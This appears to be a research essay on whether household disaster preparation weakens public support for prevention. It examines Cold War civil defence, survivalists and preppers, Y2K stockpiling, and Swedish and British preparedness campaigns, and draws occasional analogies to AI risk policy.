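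Hard Rock was to be the largest civil defence exercise in 15 years. Its planners cut the imaginary attack to less than 50 megatons because the public had reacted badly to the devastation forecast in Square Leg, a 1980 exercise that assumed more than 200. They also dropped the name "Protect and Survive" from the scenario, which the journalist Duncan Campbell took as a sign of embarrassment. Of the 54 authorities the government asked to take part, 20 refused and seven more offered only limited help. The government postponed the exercise indefinitely in 1982 and never ran it. In 1983 it introduced regulations that compelled councils to cooperate.

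CND counted this as a victory for its campaign, but the councils had other reasons for refusing besides disbelief in civil defence. All 20 that refused were run by the Labour Party, whose national executive had told councils in 1981 to do no more than the law required. They were also fighting Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government over cuts to their powers and budgets. They gave up little by refusing. Subterranea Britannica's *Civil Defence in the 1980s* notes that civil defence had attracted little money or interest, and that few councils had meaningful plans. One Welsh county, Mid Glamorgan, declared itself nuclear-free while planning a better bunker for its own officials. Protesters picketed the site with a banner reading "No Bunkers for Bureaucrats", and the council eventually dropped the plan.

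### The booklet and the missiles

Any of several events within about a year of the booklet's release could have caused the movement's growth. In December 1979 NATO decided to station American cruise missiles in Britain, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Thatcher government also chose to buy Trident, a submarine-launched nuclear missile system.

Laucht and Johnes begin with the worsening relations between the superpowers. They say British defence policies made people's fears worse, naming Protect and Survive, Trident and the closer alliance with the United States that brought the cruise missiles. They give Thompson's pamphlet an important role in mobilising people across the country, and say the protests also expressed wider anger about unemployment, spending cuts and, in Wales, rule from London. The sociologist Martin Shaw puts more weight on the missiles. He finds that CND began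 to revive only after the launch of European Nuclear Disarmament (END), an international campaign against the missiles, and the formation of local anti-missile groups.

Accounts from the peace movement tend to credit Thompson's pamphlet with helping the movement. civilresistance.info's *Protest and Survive* says it gave the movement "considerable impetus", and Salisbury CND's *Protest and Survive* (2024) says it helped spark the revival. But the pamphlet's publishers also printed END's founding appeal in it. Readers drawn by its mockery of the Home Office booklet also found a call for a nuclear-weapon-free Europe, so the booklet alone can't explain the pamphlet's success.

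The booklet and the movement may have had a common cause. Arnold (2014), in *British Civil Defence Policy in Response to the Threat of Nuclear Attack*, concludes that civil defence in this period was wholly a reaction to international affairs. If the same tensions led officials to prepare for nuclear war and citizens to protest against it, the two would have risen together even if nobody had read the booklet.

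Three comparisons suggest that the missiles and the tension mattered more. In 1963 the government issued a booklet with much the same advice about whitewashed windows and a fortnight's food, and a parliamentary committee called for its withdrawal. Yet CND shrank after that year, as the Test Ban Treaty calmed people's fears. The comparison is imperfect because officials wrote the earlier booklet mainly for public servants and volunteers. In October 1983, some three million people protested across Europe, and a British booklet can hardly explain the crowds outside Britain. Finally, the Welsh movement lost energy in the mid-1980s as superpower tensions eased, although the government was still threatening councils over civil defence in 1986.

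The membership figures weakly support the same conclusion. People read and mocked the booklet in 1980, so it might have caused a jump in membership that year, but CND grew at least as fast in 1982. However, new members recruit others, so an early increase could have led to further growth for years.

The booklet was therefore probably a secondary cause, and without the missiles it might have been remembered as a joke. It let campaigners describe nuclear war as something that would happen in the reader's own home, and Laucht and Johnes argue that anti-nuclear campaigning worked best when it pointed to direct threats to people's lives and homes.

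### How useless advice could favour prevention

The person in the worked example above stopped supporting the preventive policy because they expected preparation to cut their losses. If they then read the official instructions and decide that doors and sandbags would do nothing, they have reason to support it again. Bad advice can win support in this way only from people who had some hope of protection to lose. Many Britons may have vaguely assumed that the authorities had a plan, and the booklet showed them what it was. (Surveys of survivability beliefs, which come later, give a better idea of how common such hopes were.)

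Readers who already expected to die in a nuclear war would have learned nothing from the booklet's advice on building a refuge. But they may have thought war more likely once the government was selling instructions for burying relatives, which also raises the value of preventing it. This effect, called risk salience, doesn't depend on whether the advice is any good. Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after they saw the booklet, so the effect of risk salience can't be separated from the effect of the advice itself.

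People who lose faith in shelters also don't necessarily know what to do instead, and may simply despair. Thompson's pamphlet offered them a collective response when the private one looked absurd, which fits the evidence from Fiske and others that political efficacy distinguishes the people who become active.

People who agreed that only prevention would work could still disagree about how to prevent a war. The government thought its nuclear weapons were preventing one, and a reader who found the home refuge in Protect and Survive laughable could reasonably have concluded that Britain needed Trident. Support for giving up British weapons unilaterally stayed at around one person in four, and it fell from 31% in September 1982 to 21% in January 1983 while CND was still growing. The biggest change was that more of the people who already leaned towards disarmament joined and marched. Hirschman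 worried that private protection would lead the most committed people to leave politics, but in Britain an unconvincing version of it may have helped to get them involved.

The comparison with AI holds only where the advice is plainly too weak for the danger. Storing water in case of a cyberattack on the power grid is a reasonable precaution, so few people will conclude that preparation is hopeless. A government that offered the same checklist as its answer to uncontrollable AI might well provoke a reply like Thompson's. Even then, the anger might not be directed at those building the technology. The British government both gave the advice and bought the missiles, so mocking the booklet also discredited its weapons policy. Most advanced AI is built by private companies, which public ridicule of a government leaflet would do little to harm.

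## How survivalists differ from people who campaign for prevention

Few of the Americans who built fallout shelters around 1961 resembled survivalists. By the early 1980s, there were enough committed survivalists and nuclear freeze campaigners for psychologists to compare the two groups. Both took nuclear war seriously and had done something about it, so the differences between them may help explain why some people prepare to survive a nuclear war while others campaign to prevent one.

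### Preventable or survivable

In *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983), the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists and survivalists with a sample of the Chicago public. They asked respondents how likely a nuclear war was, whether people could prevent or survive it, who was responsible for it and how much they worried about it. They also measured respondents' political efficacy and sense of control over their own lives.

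According to Fiske's 1986 review, which included the study, the two committed groups held almost opposite beliefs. The activists thought nuclear war was preventable but not survivable, while the survivalists thought the reverse. The activists blamed governments for creating the danger but believed that citizens could and should do something about it, and they generally felt in control of their lives. The survivalists considered nuclear war fairly likely yet worried little, and they held historical forces responsible for it rather than governments or ordinary citizens.

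The survivalists also scored low on political efficacy, as one would expect of people who thought nobody could stop a war. More surprisingly, they felt they had little control over their own lives, even though building a shelter and planning an escape route look like the acts of someone who likes to be in charge. People who feel they can't control events may prepare because they can't think of anything else to do.

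| Group | Can citizens help prevent nuclear war? | Would they survive one? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Wrote to Congress, gave money, protested |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Built shelters, stored food, planned evacuations |
| Most of the American public | No | No | Nothing |

This makes the survivalists an odd example of crowding out, because someone who thinks war is inevitable has little support for prevention to lose. The people whose support is at stake are those who think a disaster is both preventable and survivable, a combination missing from the table. (British ministers held it when they defended Protect and Survive as a fallback in case deterrence failed.)

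*Don't Plan to Die* (1982), a first-person essay in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes how its writer came to believe that nuclear war was survivable. The writer studied *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a government handbook with a slide rule for calculating the range of damage, and decided that the stories about human extinction were untrue. The essay concludes that an informed and prepared family could be almost certain of long-term survival. That conclusion goes well beyond what such a handbook can support, because a family can use it to calculate how thick a shelter's walls should be, but not to predict where bombs will fall or whether crops will be harvested the following year.

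The magazine Rain distinguished two kinds of survivalist by whether they believed a nuclear war was survivable. It used a small "s" for the thousands of people who were preparing for hard times by becoming more self-reliant, and a capital "S" for anyone who held that belief, regardless of what supplies they had stored.

### Why the comparison can't show that preparing causes withdrawal

Preparing may have made the survivalists give up on politics, as Szasz's idea of political anaesthesia would predict. They might equally have given up on politics first and then built their shelters. Or their existing political views might have made them both sceptical of arms control and keen on self-reliance.

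Fiske leans towards the last explanation. She treats survivalism as a form of pro-defence activism and suspects that family, friends and group loyalties shaped the attitudes behind it, though she adds that researchers knew little about such people. A survey that questions people only once would produce the same results under all three explanations.

Fiske describes the average American, who had prepared nothing, as low on political efficacy too. This is a reason to doubt that owning a shelter makes people feel politically powerless. Survivalists differed from the public more clearly in expecting to survive.

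Survivalists' lack of worry is also hard to interpret. They may be calm because they feel protected, as risk compensation implies. But *The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 116 people, found more distress about the threat among those who believed that citizens' efforts could reduce it, and less among those who trusted political leaders. So people who see no way to prevent a war may worry less about it whether or not they have prepared for one.

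Recruiting people because they campaign or stockpile can also make the two activities look opposed when they are unrelated. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 campaign and 100 stockpile, and that neither activity affects the other. On average, ten people will do both. A researcher who studied only the 190 people who do at least one would find that 10% of the campaigners stockpile, compared with 100% of the others, and might conclude that campaigners are unusually unlikely to stockpile. But 10% of the whole town stockpiles, the same share as among the campaigners. Tyler and McGraw's public sample is therefore a better benchmark for each committed group than the other committed group is.

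The activists' confidence raises the same question of cause and effect. People may join a campaign because they think citizens can change policy, or they may come to think so through campaigning. In 1987 a group of psychologists sent 64 peace groups in British Columbia about 500 questionnaires and got 46% of them back. They acknowledged in Peace Magazine's *The B.C. Activist* that they did not know whether the characteristics they recorded were causes or effects of activism.

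Darland (1985), in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*, compared 34 activists from East Lansing, Michigan, with 59 non-activists. The activists were more confident that they could influence events, and they thought a nuclear war was more likely and would be more destructive. On a likelihood scale where 3 meant a 50–50 chance and 6 meant almost inevitable, the activists averaged about 4 and the non-activists about 2.5. Campaigners can evidently believe that a disaster will probably happen and still think it is worth trying to prevent.

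Darland's two groups differed in other ways that might explain part of the gap in confidence. The activists were on average nearly nine years older and had about two more years of education, and 39 of the non-activists were students on a course about social movements. Darland moved two of those students into the activist group after their answers showed that they had done a good deal of antinuclear work.

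The experiment in *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* avoids these problems. Arousing fear increased activism among women but decreased it among men. Averaging across both sexes could have hidden these effects entirely. The data also fitted a model in which people's sense of power over political events directly affected their intentions. The experiment varied people's fear but not their preparedness, so it can't show whether owning a shelter would have made anyone less active.

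### What the rest of the public believed

Activists and survivalists were both tiny minorities. Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies carried out between 1945 and the mid-1980s, mostly surveys of adults, and described a public that had grown much more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. The share of Americans who rated their own chances as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% by the early 1980s. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the armed forces would either protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. People also still talked then about what life would be like after an attack, whereas thirty years later they no longer expected to live to see it.

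Official reassurance therefore had less public hope to build on in 1980 than in 1955. About three in ten Americans still rated their chances as better than poor or had no opinion. If the British were similar, only a minority of those who read their government's advice had any real hope of protection to lose.

Most Americans also wanted prevention. Fiske reports that 77% favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, in which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, but did not support a unilateral one. Support differed little by age, sex, income or education. Yet most people took no action, such as writing to their representatives, joining or funding a campaign, or signing a petition.

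Fiske compares the public to a friend of hers with cancer, who believed she had one chance in three of dying and could do nothing to change the odds. The friend rarely thought about it and carried on with her life. Fiske argues that the public's inaction, which other psychologists saw as denial, was reasonable if people were right that their efforts would make no difference. She points out that nobody really knew whether they were right.

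These figures allow a rough test of whether believing in survival weakens support for prevention. If it did, support should have risen as the belief declined. But Fiske describes support for a mutual freeze as having held firm since 1945, while the share of people expecting to die rose by about 30 percentage points. The weapons, the Soviet Union and the proposals pollsters asked about all changed over those decades, but a strong effect should still have shown up in the trend.

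### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath in Kansas and Missouri. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports an audience of about 100 million people, which was nearly half the country. The film contradicted Reagan administration officials, who had been describing nuclear war as survivable. One of them, Thomas K. Jones, said that people could shelter in ditches covered with doors and earth, and that everyone would make it if there were "enough shovels to go around".

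Both sides expected it to change minds. Freeze campaigners got hold of advance copies and organised viewing parties and vigils. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and the White House communications director complained that it would leave viewers feeling hopeless and not teach them how to prevent such a war.

Psychologists did dozens of studies of the film. Fiske finds that its main effect was to make people think more about nuclear war, whether or not they had watched it, which suggests that the publicity mattered more than the film. The effect faded within several weeks. People also became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own survival. Some called a toll-free number or contacted antinuclear groups, mostly for information.

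Fiske cites more than a dozen studies of *The Day After*, using national, local and classroom samples, and none found that it affected people's nuclear policy preferences. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples before and after the broadcast and found no shift in views about armaments, but a surprising rise in support for President Reagan. One possible reason, suggested by Overpeck's account, is that Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film and said that the horror of nuclear war was exactly why the United States kept a deterrent.

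If risk compensation is strong, people who stop expecting to survive should become more supportive of prevention. The film lowered expectations of survival across the country, but support for a freeze did not change. However, support had limited room to rise, since most people already favoured a freeze and few had expected to survive. The film also did not discuss which policy would prevent a war. Overpeck describes a television programme that followed two politically active families as they watched. The family that supported deterrence saw the film as propaganda for disarmament, while the family that supported the freeze saw it as a slap in the face for the complacent.

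The evidence on the film's effect on political efficacy is mixed. Fiske's review reports essentially no effect. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989), which surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, found that people felt less able to help prevent a war, rated their chances of survival lower and had less desire to survive. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

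This fits poorly with the view that people act only when they feel effective. Fear may have raised their intentions even though their confidence fell, or saying that one intends to help may be easy. Evidence about what they did afterward is mixed. Fiske found no flood of letters or calls to the White House, while Overpeck reports that White House switchboard operators needed a day to count the calls. Six months later, some teenagers told reporters that the film had encouraged them to vote, but another called it a flop and said his friends had soon tired of discussing it.

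Fiske advised campaigners to combine frightening messages with an action that people believe is politically effective and feel able to take. *The Day After* didn't offer one, and a drama about an AI disaster could easily omit one too. Such a drama might shift opinion more than the 1983 film did, because Americans had been forming views about nuclear weapons for almost forty years by then, while most AI policies are new to the public. It might also help whichever politician presented a plan on television afterwards.

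### From survivalists to preppers

The word "prepper" has largely replaced "survivalist", and the people themselves seem to have changed as well. The sociologist Richard Mitchell spent years among survivalist groups for *Dancing at Armageddon* (2002). He found people who enjoyed inventing, making and imagining things at least as much as they feared collapse. *Bunker* (2020), by the geographer Bradley Garrett, describes more expensive preparations, such as buying space in converted missile silos and military bunkers.

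Most preppers make modest preparations. For *Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns*, Mills (2018) interviewed 39 preppers in 18 American states in 2014. He recruited them through prepping websites and often stayed with a family for three or four days, helping with the livestock and looking over the supplies. Only one married couple had a bunker. Most had enough food for a few weeks or months, stored in a garage, a spare bedroom or under the stairs.

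They didn't expect the end of civilisation either. A man Mills calls Ray thought that most things would "get repaired to a reasonable extent within a few months". Ten of the preppers compared their stores to an insurance policy. When asked what they were preparing for, they tended to list several dangers, such as terrorism, disease, economic collapse and the failure of the power grid, without thinking any of them particularly likely.

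The survivalists of the early 1980s regarded war as likely but worried little, whereas Mills's preppers were unsure that anything would happen and felt anxious anyway. Their worries followed the news. Without prompting, 32 of the 39 mentioned Ebola and the Islamic State, the two biggest disaster stories of the period. Many also traced their first interest in prepping to television coverage of Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Prominent news coverage of disasters seems to have led them to prepare, and continued coverage kept them worried afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stockpiling supplies brings peace of mind.

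Official advice contributed too. One man became keener to prepare after learning that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) recommended keeping two weeks' water, and another began by planning for local floods and later widened his preparations. Modest government advice can therefore lead some people to prepare much more than it recommends. It is difficult to say how often this happens, because Mills spoke only to people who had become preppers, not to those who followed the same advice and stopped there.

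Mills's work has a larger gap on the question of whether preparing crowds out support for prevention. He studied what preppers expected to happen, and he had no comparison group of similar people who did not prepare. His interviews can rule out the claim that all preppers expect an apocalypse, but not show whether a prepper is less likely than a neighbour to support better flood defences or stricter control of dangerous technology.

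### Trust, party politics and neighbours

Preppers differ in their attitudes to government. Some of those Mills met had faith in official disaster planning, while others had lost it after Katrina. Mills says in the University of Kent's *Forget ‘Obamageddon’, ‘Prepping’ is now part of mainstream US politics and culture* that many preppers expect the government's response to a disaster to be inadequate. But someone who doubts that rescuers will arrive within three days may still think the state can help prevent disasters, for example by inspecting dams.

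Party politics matters a good deal to prepping. Mills's later article *Obamageddon* describes fear of Barack Obama's presidency as central to many preppers' activities, although much of what they feared lay outside the politics of the older survivalist right. After Donald Trump took office, a Liberal Prepper group attracted more than 2,500 members, and Reason (2017) compared its members to the conservatives who had stored food and ammunition under Obama. According to AlterNet's *'Liberal preppers' are getting ready for Trump's second presidency*, moderators of several liberal prepping forums told the journalist Olga Khazan that interest had risen sharply after the 2024 election.

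If prepping rises among whichever side has just lost power, some of it is probably a response to having less influence over the government. This fits Hirschman's account, in which people turn to exit when voice seems unlikely to work. The withdrawal may also be temporary, since a person who stocks up in response to an election is paying attention to politics and may well vote in the next one. However, forum memberships are weak evidence, since they cover only a few thousand unusually interested people. Nobody has shown that the same people prepared more and campaigned less after a defeat.

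Researchers who have studied preppers disagree about how prepping affects people's sense of obligation to others. In *Prepping for Revenge*, Roux studied conservative preppers, mainly in Arizona, and argues that preparing for collapse weakened shared obligations and fed a politics of revenge. In *America’s Battle Against Another Virus*, Bounds connects her research among New York preppers during the pandemic to the ways resilient communities organise, including against federal immigration enforcement. Mills cites an ethnography of a local prepping group whose members explored how to help their whole community cope better with a disaster.

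Preparing for disaster could plausibly lead people to buy a gun and keep quiet if they expect their neighbours to become looters, or to get to know their neighbours if they expect them to be useful. Living in an apartment block in New York may also encourage more cooperation than living in a remote house in Arizona. But helping neighbours after a disaster is different from campaigning to prevent one. Neighbours who share a generator may be very public-spirited without having any opinion about how to make power cuts less common.

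du Plessis and Husted, in *Prepping as implicit activism*, make a similar distinction. Conventional activists deliberately try to bring about collective change. Preppers generally do not, though du Plessis and Husted argue that their way of living can have political effects that they never intended. A household that needs less from shops and utilities might, for example, show others that such a life is possible. This kind of influence would be slow and uncertain, and it is no substitute for someone who will turn up to a hearing.

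### Whether ordinary stockpilers resemble survivalists

Committed survivalists are a small share of the people who prepare for disaster. Mills cites estimates of three to five million American preppers, and many more households keep some supplies for storms. The Nation's *The Doomsday Prepper Caucus* recounts that in 1987 the journalist James Coates distinguished harmless "small-s survivalists" from the violent right-wing fringe that was his main subject. In the more recent fieldwork behind Sapiens' *For Preppers, the Apocalypse Is Just Another Disaster*, most preppers were ordinary people getting ready for a power cut, a flood or, less probably, a terrorist attack.

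Ordinary stockpilers have little in common with the survivalists whom Tyler and McGraw studied, who distinctively believed that a catastrophe was unavoidable and that they personally would survive it. Someone who stores two weeks' worth of water because FEMA recommends it need not believe either. Ordinary stockpilers are probably more like the shelter builders of 1963, who showed no clear sign of crowding out.

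The same person may also hold different beliefs about different AI dangers. Someone could think that a blackout caused by an AI-assisted cyberattack is preventable and survivable, while losing control of a very capable system would be preventable but not survivable. Storing water might then make them less interested in preventing the blackout, but no less interested in preventing the loss of control. More people would come to share the survivalists' combination of beliefs if they repeatedly heard that an AI catastrophe was inevitable and that sensible families would be all right.

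## Household stockpiling for Y2K and in Sweden's civil defence

Households can also prepare as a small part of a much larger programme that others run. In 1999, when the Y2K fault in how computers stored dates threatened to disrupt everyday services, American officials advised families to keep a few days' food at home while programmers repaired the computers. Swedish officials now ask for something similar as part of national defence. In these cases too, supplies at home could make people care less about collective measures, but people could see that the collective work was going on.

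### The Year 2000 fault and its repair

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected* explained at the time that computers with such programs would read 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60 instead of 40. Similar errors could affect pensions, interest payments and anything else that depended on a date. Programmers could add the missing digits or make the program treat low numbers as years after 2000. Most repairs were simple, but someone had to find every date in a huge amount of old code, and nobody could postpone the deadline.

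Companies and public bodies repaired their own computers, while the federal government pressed them to do it and tracked their progress. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had worked since April 1998 to study the problem, raise awareness of it and recommend laws to encourage organisations to prepare, according to its report *Y2K Aftermath*. The White House Office of Management and Budget reported on federal agencies every quarter and published its eleventh report, *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion*, in mid-December 1999. Industries also surveyed their members. Transport Topics' *Experts Foresee Few Y2K Problems* reports that 88% of 198 trucking companies had their systems ready and another 9% were doing final checks.

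John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, told Congress in November 1999 that the power grid, telephone networks, banks and main transport systems would keep working. But he also said that "not every system will be fixed" in time (International Information Programs, *Text*, 1999).

### Preparing as if for a winter storm

Because some uncertainty remained, officials told people to prepare as they would for a winter storm, by storing several days' food, water and medicine, having some extra cash and keeping the car's tank more than half full (*The Millennium Spin*, Government Executive, 1999). The President's Council advised storing three days' worth of food and water (Van Orden, *Y2K preparation based on prudence, not panic, officials say*, 1999). Koskinen planned to take the last flight from Washington to New York on New Year's Eve to show that flying was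 safe.

Gallup mentions reports of alarmed citizens going much further by building bunkers, storing food and arming themselves. A speaker quoted by Baptist Press compared advising people to buy guns with shouting "fire!" in a crowded theatre, and feared that irresponsible reporting would spoil six years of repair work. Gallup also quotes a report, issued 100 days before the date change, in which the Senate committee criticised both "sensationalists" who spread rumours of massive failures and companies and countries that played down real problems to protect their image.

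Gallup asked Americans an open question about the precautions they planned for Y2K. In other Gallup polls, interviewers named specific precautions and asked about each. CBS News' *Poll* covers what people said, after 2000 had begun, about the precautions they had taken.

| What people said | When | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would store extra food (open question) | March 1999 | 22% | Gallup |
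| Would store extra food (open question) | Late 1999 | 23% | Gallup |
| Would stockpile food and water (asked directly) | December 1998 | 26% | Gallup |
| Would stockpile food and water (asked directly) | Late 1999 | 42% | Gallup |
| Would withdraw all their money from the bank (asked directly) | December 1998 | 16% | Gallup |
| Would withdraw all their money from the bank (asked directly) | Late 1999 | 6% | Gallup |
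| Had stocked up on food or water | After the date change | About 25% | CBS News |
| Had done nothing to prepare | After the date change | 61% | CBS News |

Answers to the open question were much closer to what people later said they had done. Many of those who said yes to the direct question probably never followed through, or were just agreeing with a sensible suggestion. For the same reasons, polls about preparing for AI disasters could easily overestimate how many people will prepare.

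On 31 December Koskinen told Reuters that there were no reports of significant changes in what consumers were buying (quoted in Tedium, 2016). That is compatible with a quarter of the public stocking up. If a quarter of households each bought three extra days' food over one month, total food sales would rise by only 2.5%.

Answers to the direct questions also suggest that stockpiling did not depend much on fear. Over the year, people became less interested in drastic steps such as emptying their bank accounts, and by the end few expected serious economic damage. But more people said they would store food and water, an inexpensive step that officials recommended.

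The Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999) reports that, of 515 people polled in the Chicago area, 40% planned to stock bottled water and 34% food. Many of them expected no computer problems but wanted supplies in case other people emptied the supermarkets. A rush on the shops or the banks would have caused a shortage even if every computer worked, so households could harm a collective effort without changing their political views. This risk gave officials a good reason to recommend three days' supplies and discourage hoarding.

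### Whether stockpiling competed with the repair

Stockpiling took no labour or money away from the Y2K repairs. Programmers did that work for their employers, and families could do almost nothing to help or hinder it. Polls also show little sign that stockpiling weakened public support for the repairs. After the new year began with few failures, CBS News found that 63% of Americans credited the time and effort spent on repairs, while 32% thought the problems had never been serious. Most thought the effort had been worthwhile.

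Comparing people who had stocked up with people who hadn't would be more informative, but it would still be hard to tell whether stockpiling had changed anyone's mind about the repairs. An earlier CBS News poll found the public increasingly sceptical that the repairs would be finished in time, and people with such doubts had a good reason to buy water. Doubt about the repairs might therefore have led people to stockpile, rather than the other way round. Distrust of tap water may likewise lead people to buy bottled water.

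Another reason Y2K is a weak test of crowding out is that hardly anyone opposed the repair. In the worked example above, a person stopped supporting a policy because preparation reduced its value to them below its cost. Most citizens would not have noticed the cost of the repair, so they had no reason to oppose it even if their supplies had made it much less valuable to them. Organisations also had their own strong reasons to do the work, since a bank that failed to fix its ledgers would have been among the first to suffer.

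Rules for AI developers are more contested. Much of the harm from a dangerous system would fall on people outside the company that built it, so the company has less reason to prevent that harm on its own initiative than the bank had for fixing its ledgers. Public support therefore matters more for AI than it did for Y2K, and losing even a little of it could do more damage.

When prevention succeeds, people also have little to remember. In a YouGov poll more than two decades after Y2K, 52% of Americans aged 30 and over said the bug had caused no disruption, and 4% said it had caused major disruption. Only 7% remembered their family stockpiling supplies. If AI regulation worked equally well, many people would probably conclude that they had never needed it.

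### Household supplies as a duty in Sweden

Sweden's civil defence is a more demanding programme than the Y2K repair, and the authorities give households a formal part in it. In 2018 the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) sent 4.8 million households a brochure, *Om krisen eller kriget kommer* ("If Crisis or War Comes"), with tips on home supplies and pages on false information, the country's defence, attacks on Sweden, warning signals and shelters. The agency printed 5.2 million copies of a new version in November 2024, according to MSB's *Snart landar broschyren Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2024).

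In the later version, MSB (2024) wrote that if Sweden is attacked, "everyone must do their part" to defend its independence and democracy, and told readers they were part of the country's emergency preparedness. Residents also have a legal total defence duty from the year they turn 16 to the year they turn 70.

The authorities justify household supplies mainly by their benefit to other people. *Your individual responsibility in the event of crisis or war*, from the County Administrative Board, tells residents that they must manage on their own at first "so that the most vulnerable members of society can get the help they need". The reasoning is that rescuers and public stores can't reach everyone in the first days of a crisis, so each household that can look after itself leaves more help for others. Stockpiling of this kind therefore benefits the public as well as the household, whereas Szasz's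 inverted quarantine has no such public benefit.

The Swedish state is also visibly preparing. The Government Offices of Sweden's *This is civil defence* says that civil defence begins with individuals and their own preparedness, but sets this within a bill on total defence for 2025 to 2030. Driscoll's *Action stations* (2026) notes that Sweden brought back conscription in 2017 and plans to double it by 2030. Semafor's *UK government urges public to stockpile food* (2026) reports that the Swedish state announced this year that it would start building reserves of food, fuel and power.

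### What the Swedish campaigns changed

In *Staten som kommunikatör*, the political scientists Brommesson and Bengtsson (2019) asked the same people the same questions immediately before the 2018 campaign and two weeks after it. After the campaign, respondents assigned more responsibility for preparedness to various actors, including citizens. They did not shift responsibility from public bodies to citizens, as would be expected if asking households to prepare relieved the state of its own responsibility. Trust in the authorities and in their preparedness did not change significantly. Respondents did not generally see more risk or feel more fear, except about severe power cuts and attempts to destabilise democracy.

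This is some of the best evidence available on official preparedness advice because the study followed individuals over time and included questions about the state as well as the household. It is evidence against the idea that people treat responsibility as a fixed amount, assigning less to the government when they take on more themselves. However, the study had no comparison group that missed the campaign, and two weeks is a short time. Believing that an authority is responsible for preparedness also requires nothing of people, unlike paying higher taxes for it or serving as a conscript.

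MSB ran its own surveys around the 2024 brochure, which MSB's *Undersökning visar* (2025) reports. About 2,000 people answered the later survey.

| What people said | September 2024, before the brochure | Early 2025, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to strengthen their own preparedness | 57% | 63% |
| Know how Sweden's preparedness for crisis and war looks | 30% | 38% |
| Agree that the total defence duty applies from 16 to 70 | 42% | 49% |
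| Know where to find information on preparing | 58% | 68% |

In the later survey, 43% said they already had at least a week's supplies, and 76% said they would be willing to help defend the country through civil defence. MSB gives no earlier figure for willingness, so the brochure may not have affected it. But the results show that a population can be fairly well stocked and still willing to contribute, which would be hard to explain if having supplies generally made people withdraw from public life.

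More people reacted with worry to the new brochure than to the 2018 one (39% against 24%), while about the same share felt a sense of responsibility (45% against 47%). MSB's project leader, Christina Andersson, attributed the extra worry to the worse security situation, which seems right. In January 2024, months before the new brochure, officials had warned publicly that war could come to Sweden. MSB's *Undersökning om allmänhetens reaktioner efter skarpa krigsuttalanden* (2024) found that 38% of people became more worried and one in three thought more about their supplies at home. A frightening message about a collective danger can thus make people think about their own supplies, even when the speaker wants them to do more than prepare.

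The campaigns reached some groups better than others. Eriksson and Denk (2024), in *Medborgarengagemang i hemberedskap i kampanj- och kristider*, found the most engagement among people who were probably best able to cope without public help. A summary by Örebro University adds that engagement in home preparedness varied with political engagement, trust in other people, confidence in the authorities and social background. This weakens the argument from duty, because people who could already manage alone would have made few demands on rescuers, so their extra supplies free up less help for others than the authorities hope.

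PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk awareness and preparedness of the EU population* describes Swedes as better prepared than other Europeans and slightly more trusting of public authorities. Household preparation can therefore coexist with trust in the state, although for some American preppers it expresses distrust. Swedes may follow official advice because they already believe that the state will do its part, so the same brochure might work differently where people doubt that.

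### Three days of supplies in Britain and the EU

In March 2025 the European Commission published a preparedness strategy that encouraged EU households to keep essential supplies for at least 72 hours. Britain's "Be Ready" campaign, launched in October 2026, is also based on preparing for three days of disruption, which the Cabinet Office says is the standard in France, Ireland and the Netherlands. The campaign will run for three years, and more than 500 charities, businesses and other organisations have agreed to spread its messages.

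An official promised the *Financial Times* before the launch that it would not be "anything like 'duck and cover'", the American Cold War campaign (quoted in Midlane, *Brits Told to Stockpile Water and Tinned Food*, 2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Britons that they needed to be better prepared (Gulf Times, *Don't panic*, 2026).

Bottled water sales rose by 67% and hand sanitiser sales by 83% after the Be Ready campaign launched, according to figures from the research company Worldpanel reported in *Bottled water sales up 67 per cent after Be Ready campaign launch* (Ingham, 2026). Worldpanel described this as stocking up rather than panic buying. About 30% of Britons keep emergency supplies, according to YouGov's *Three in ten Britons have an emergency stockpile*.

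None of these figures shows whether the buyers now expect more or less from the government. The Cabinet Office could find out through its large survey of what people think about emergencies and how they have prepared for them. It published the latest results, the *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2026), two months before the launch. Repeating the survey with a question or two about public spending on prevention would provide something close to the Swedish before-and-after comparison.

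Critics have accused the government of passing its own duties to citizens. *The government isn't prepared for a national supply-chain emergency*, from the anonymous newsletter The Whip Line (2026), sums up Burnham's message as "make your own arrangements" and calls it survivalism. McRae (2026), in *How can you buy food to prepare for a crisis*, objects that the poorest people can't afford to stockpile and that food banks are already at breaking point.

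Driscoll, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, doubts that the state prepares well either. Ministers largely ignored the lessons of a 2016 pandemic exercise, and when Covid arrived, only a third of the masks in England's stockpile were usable. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Driscoll prepared for nuclear war with batteries, candles, a camping light and a power pack.

At the launch, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had given much the same answer as Sweden. "Those who can follow this advice should follow this advice", he said, because it lets the emergency services concentrate on people who need more support. The Cabinet Office adds that it worked with charities that support people who use food banks, and that some steps are free, such as joining a register that utility companies use to identify people who need extra help.

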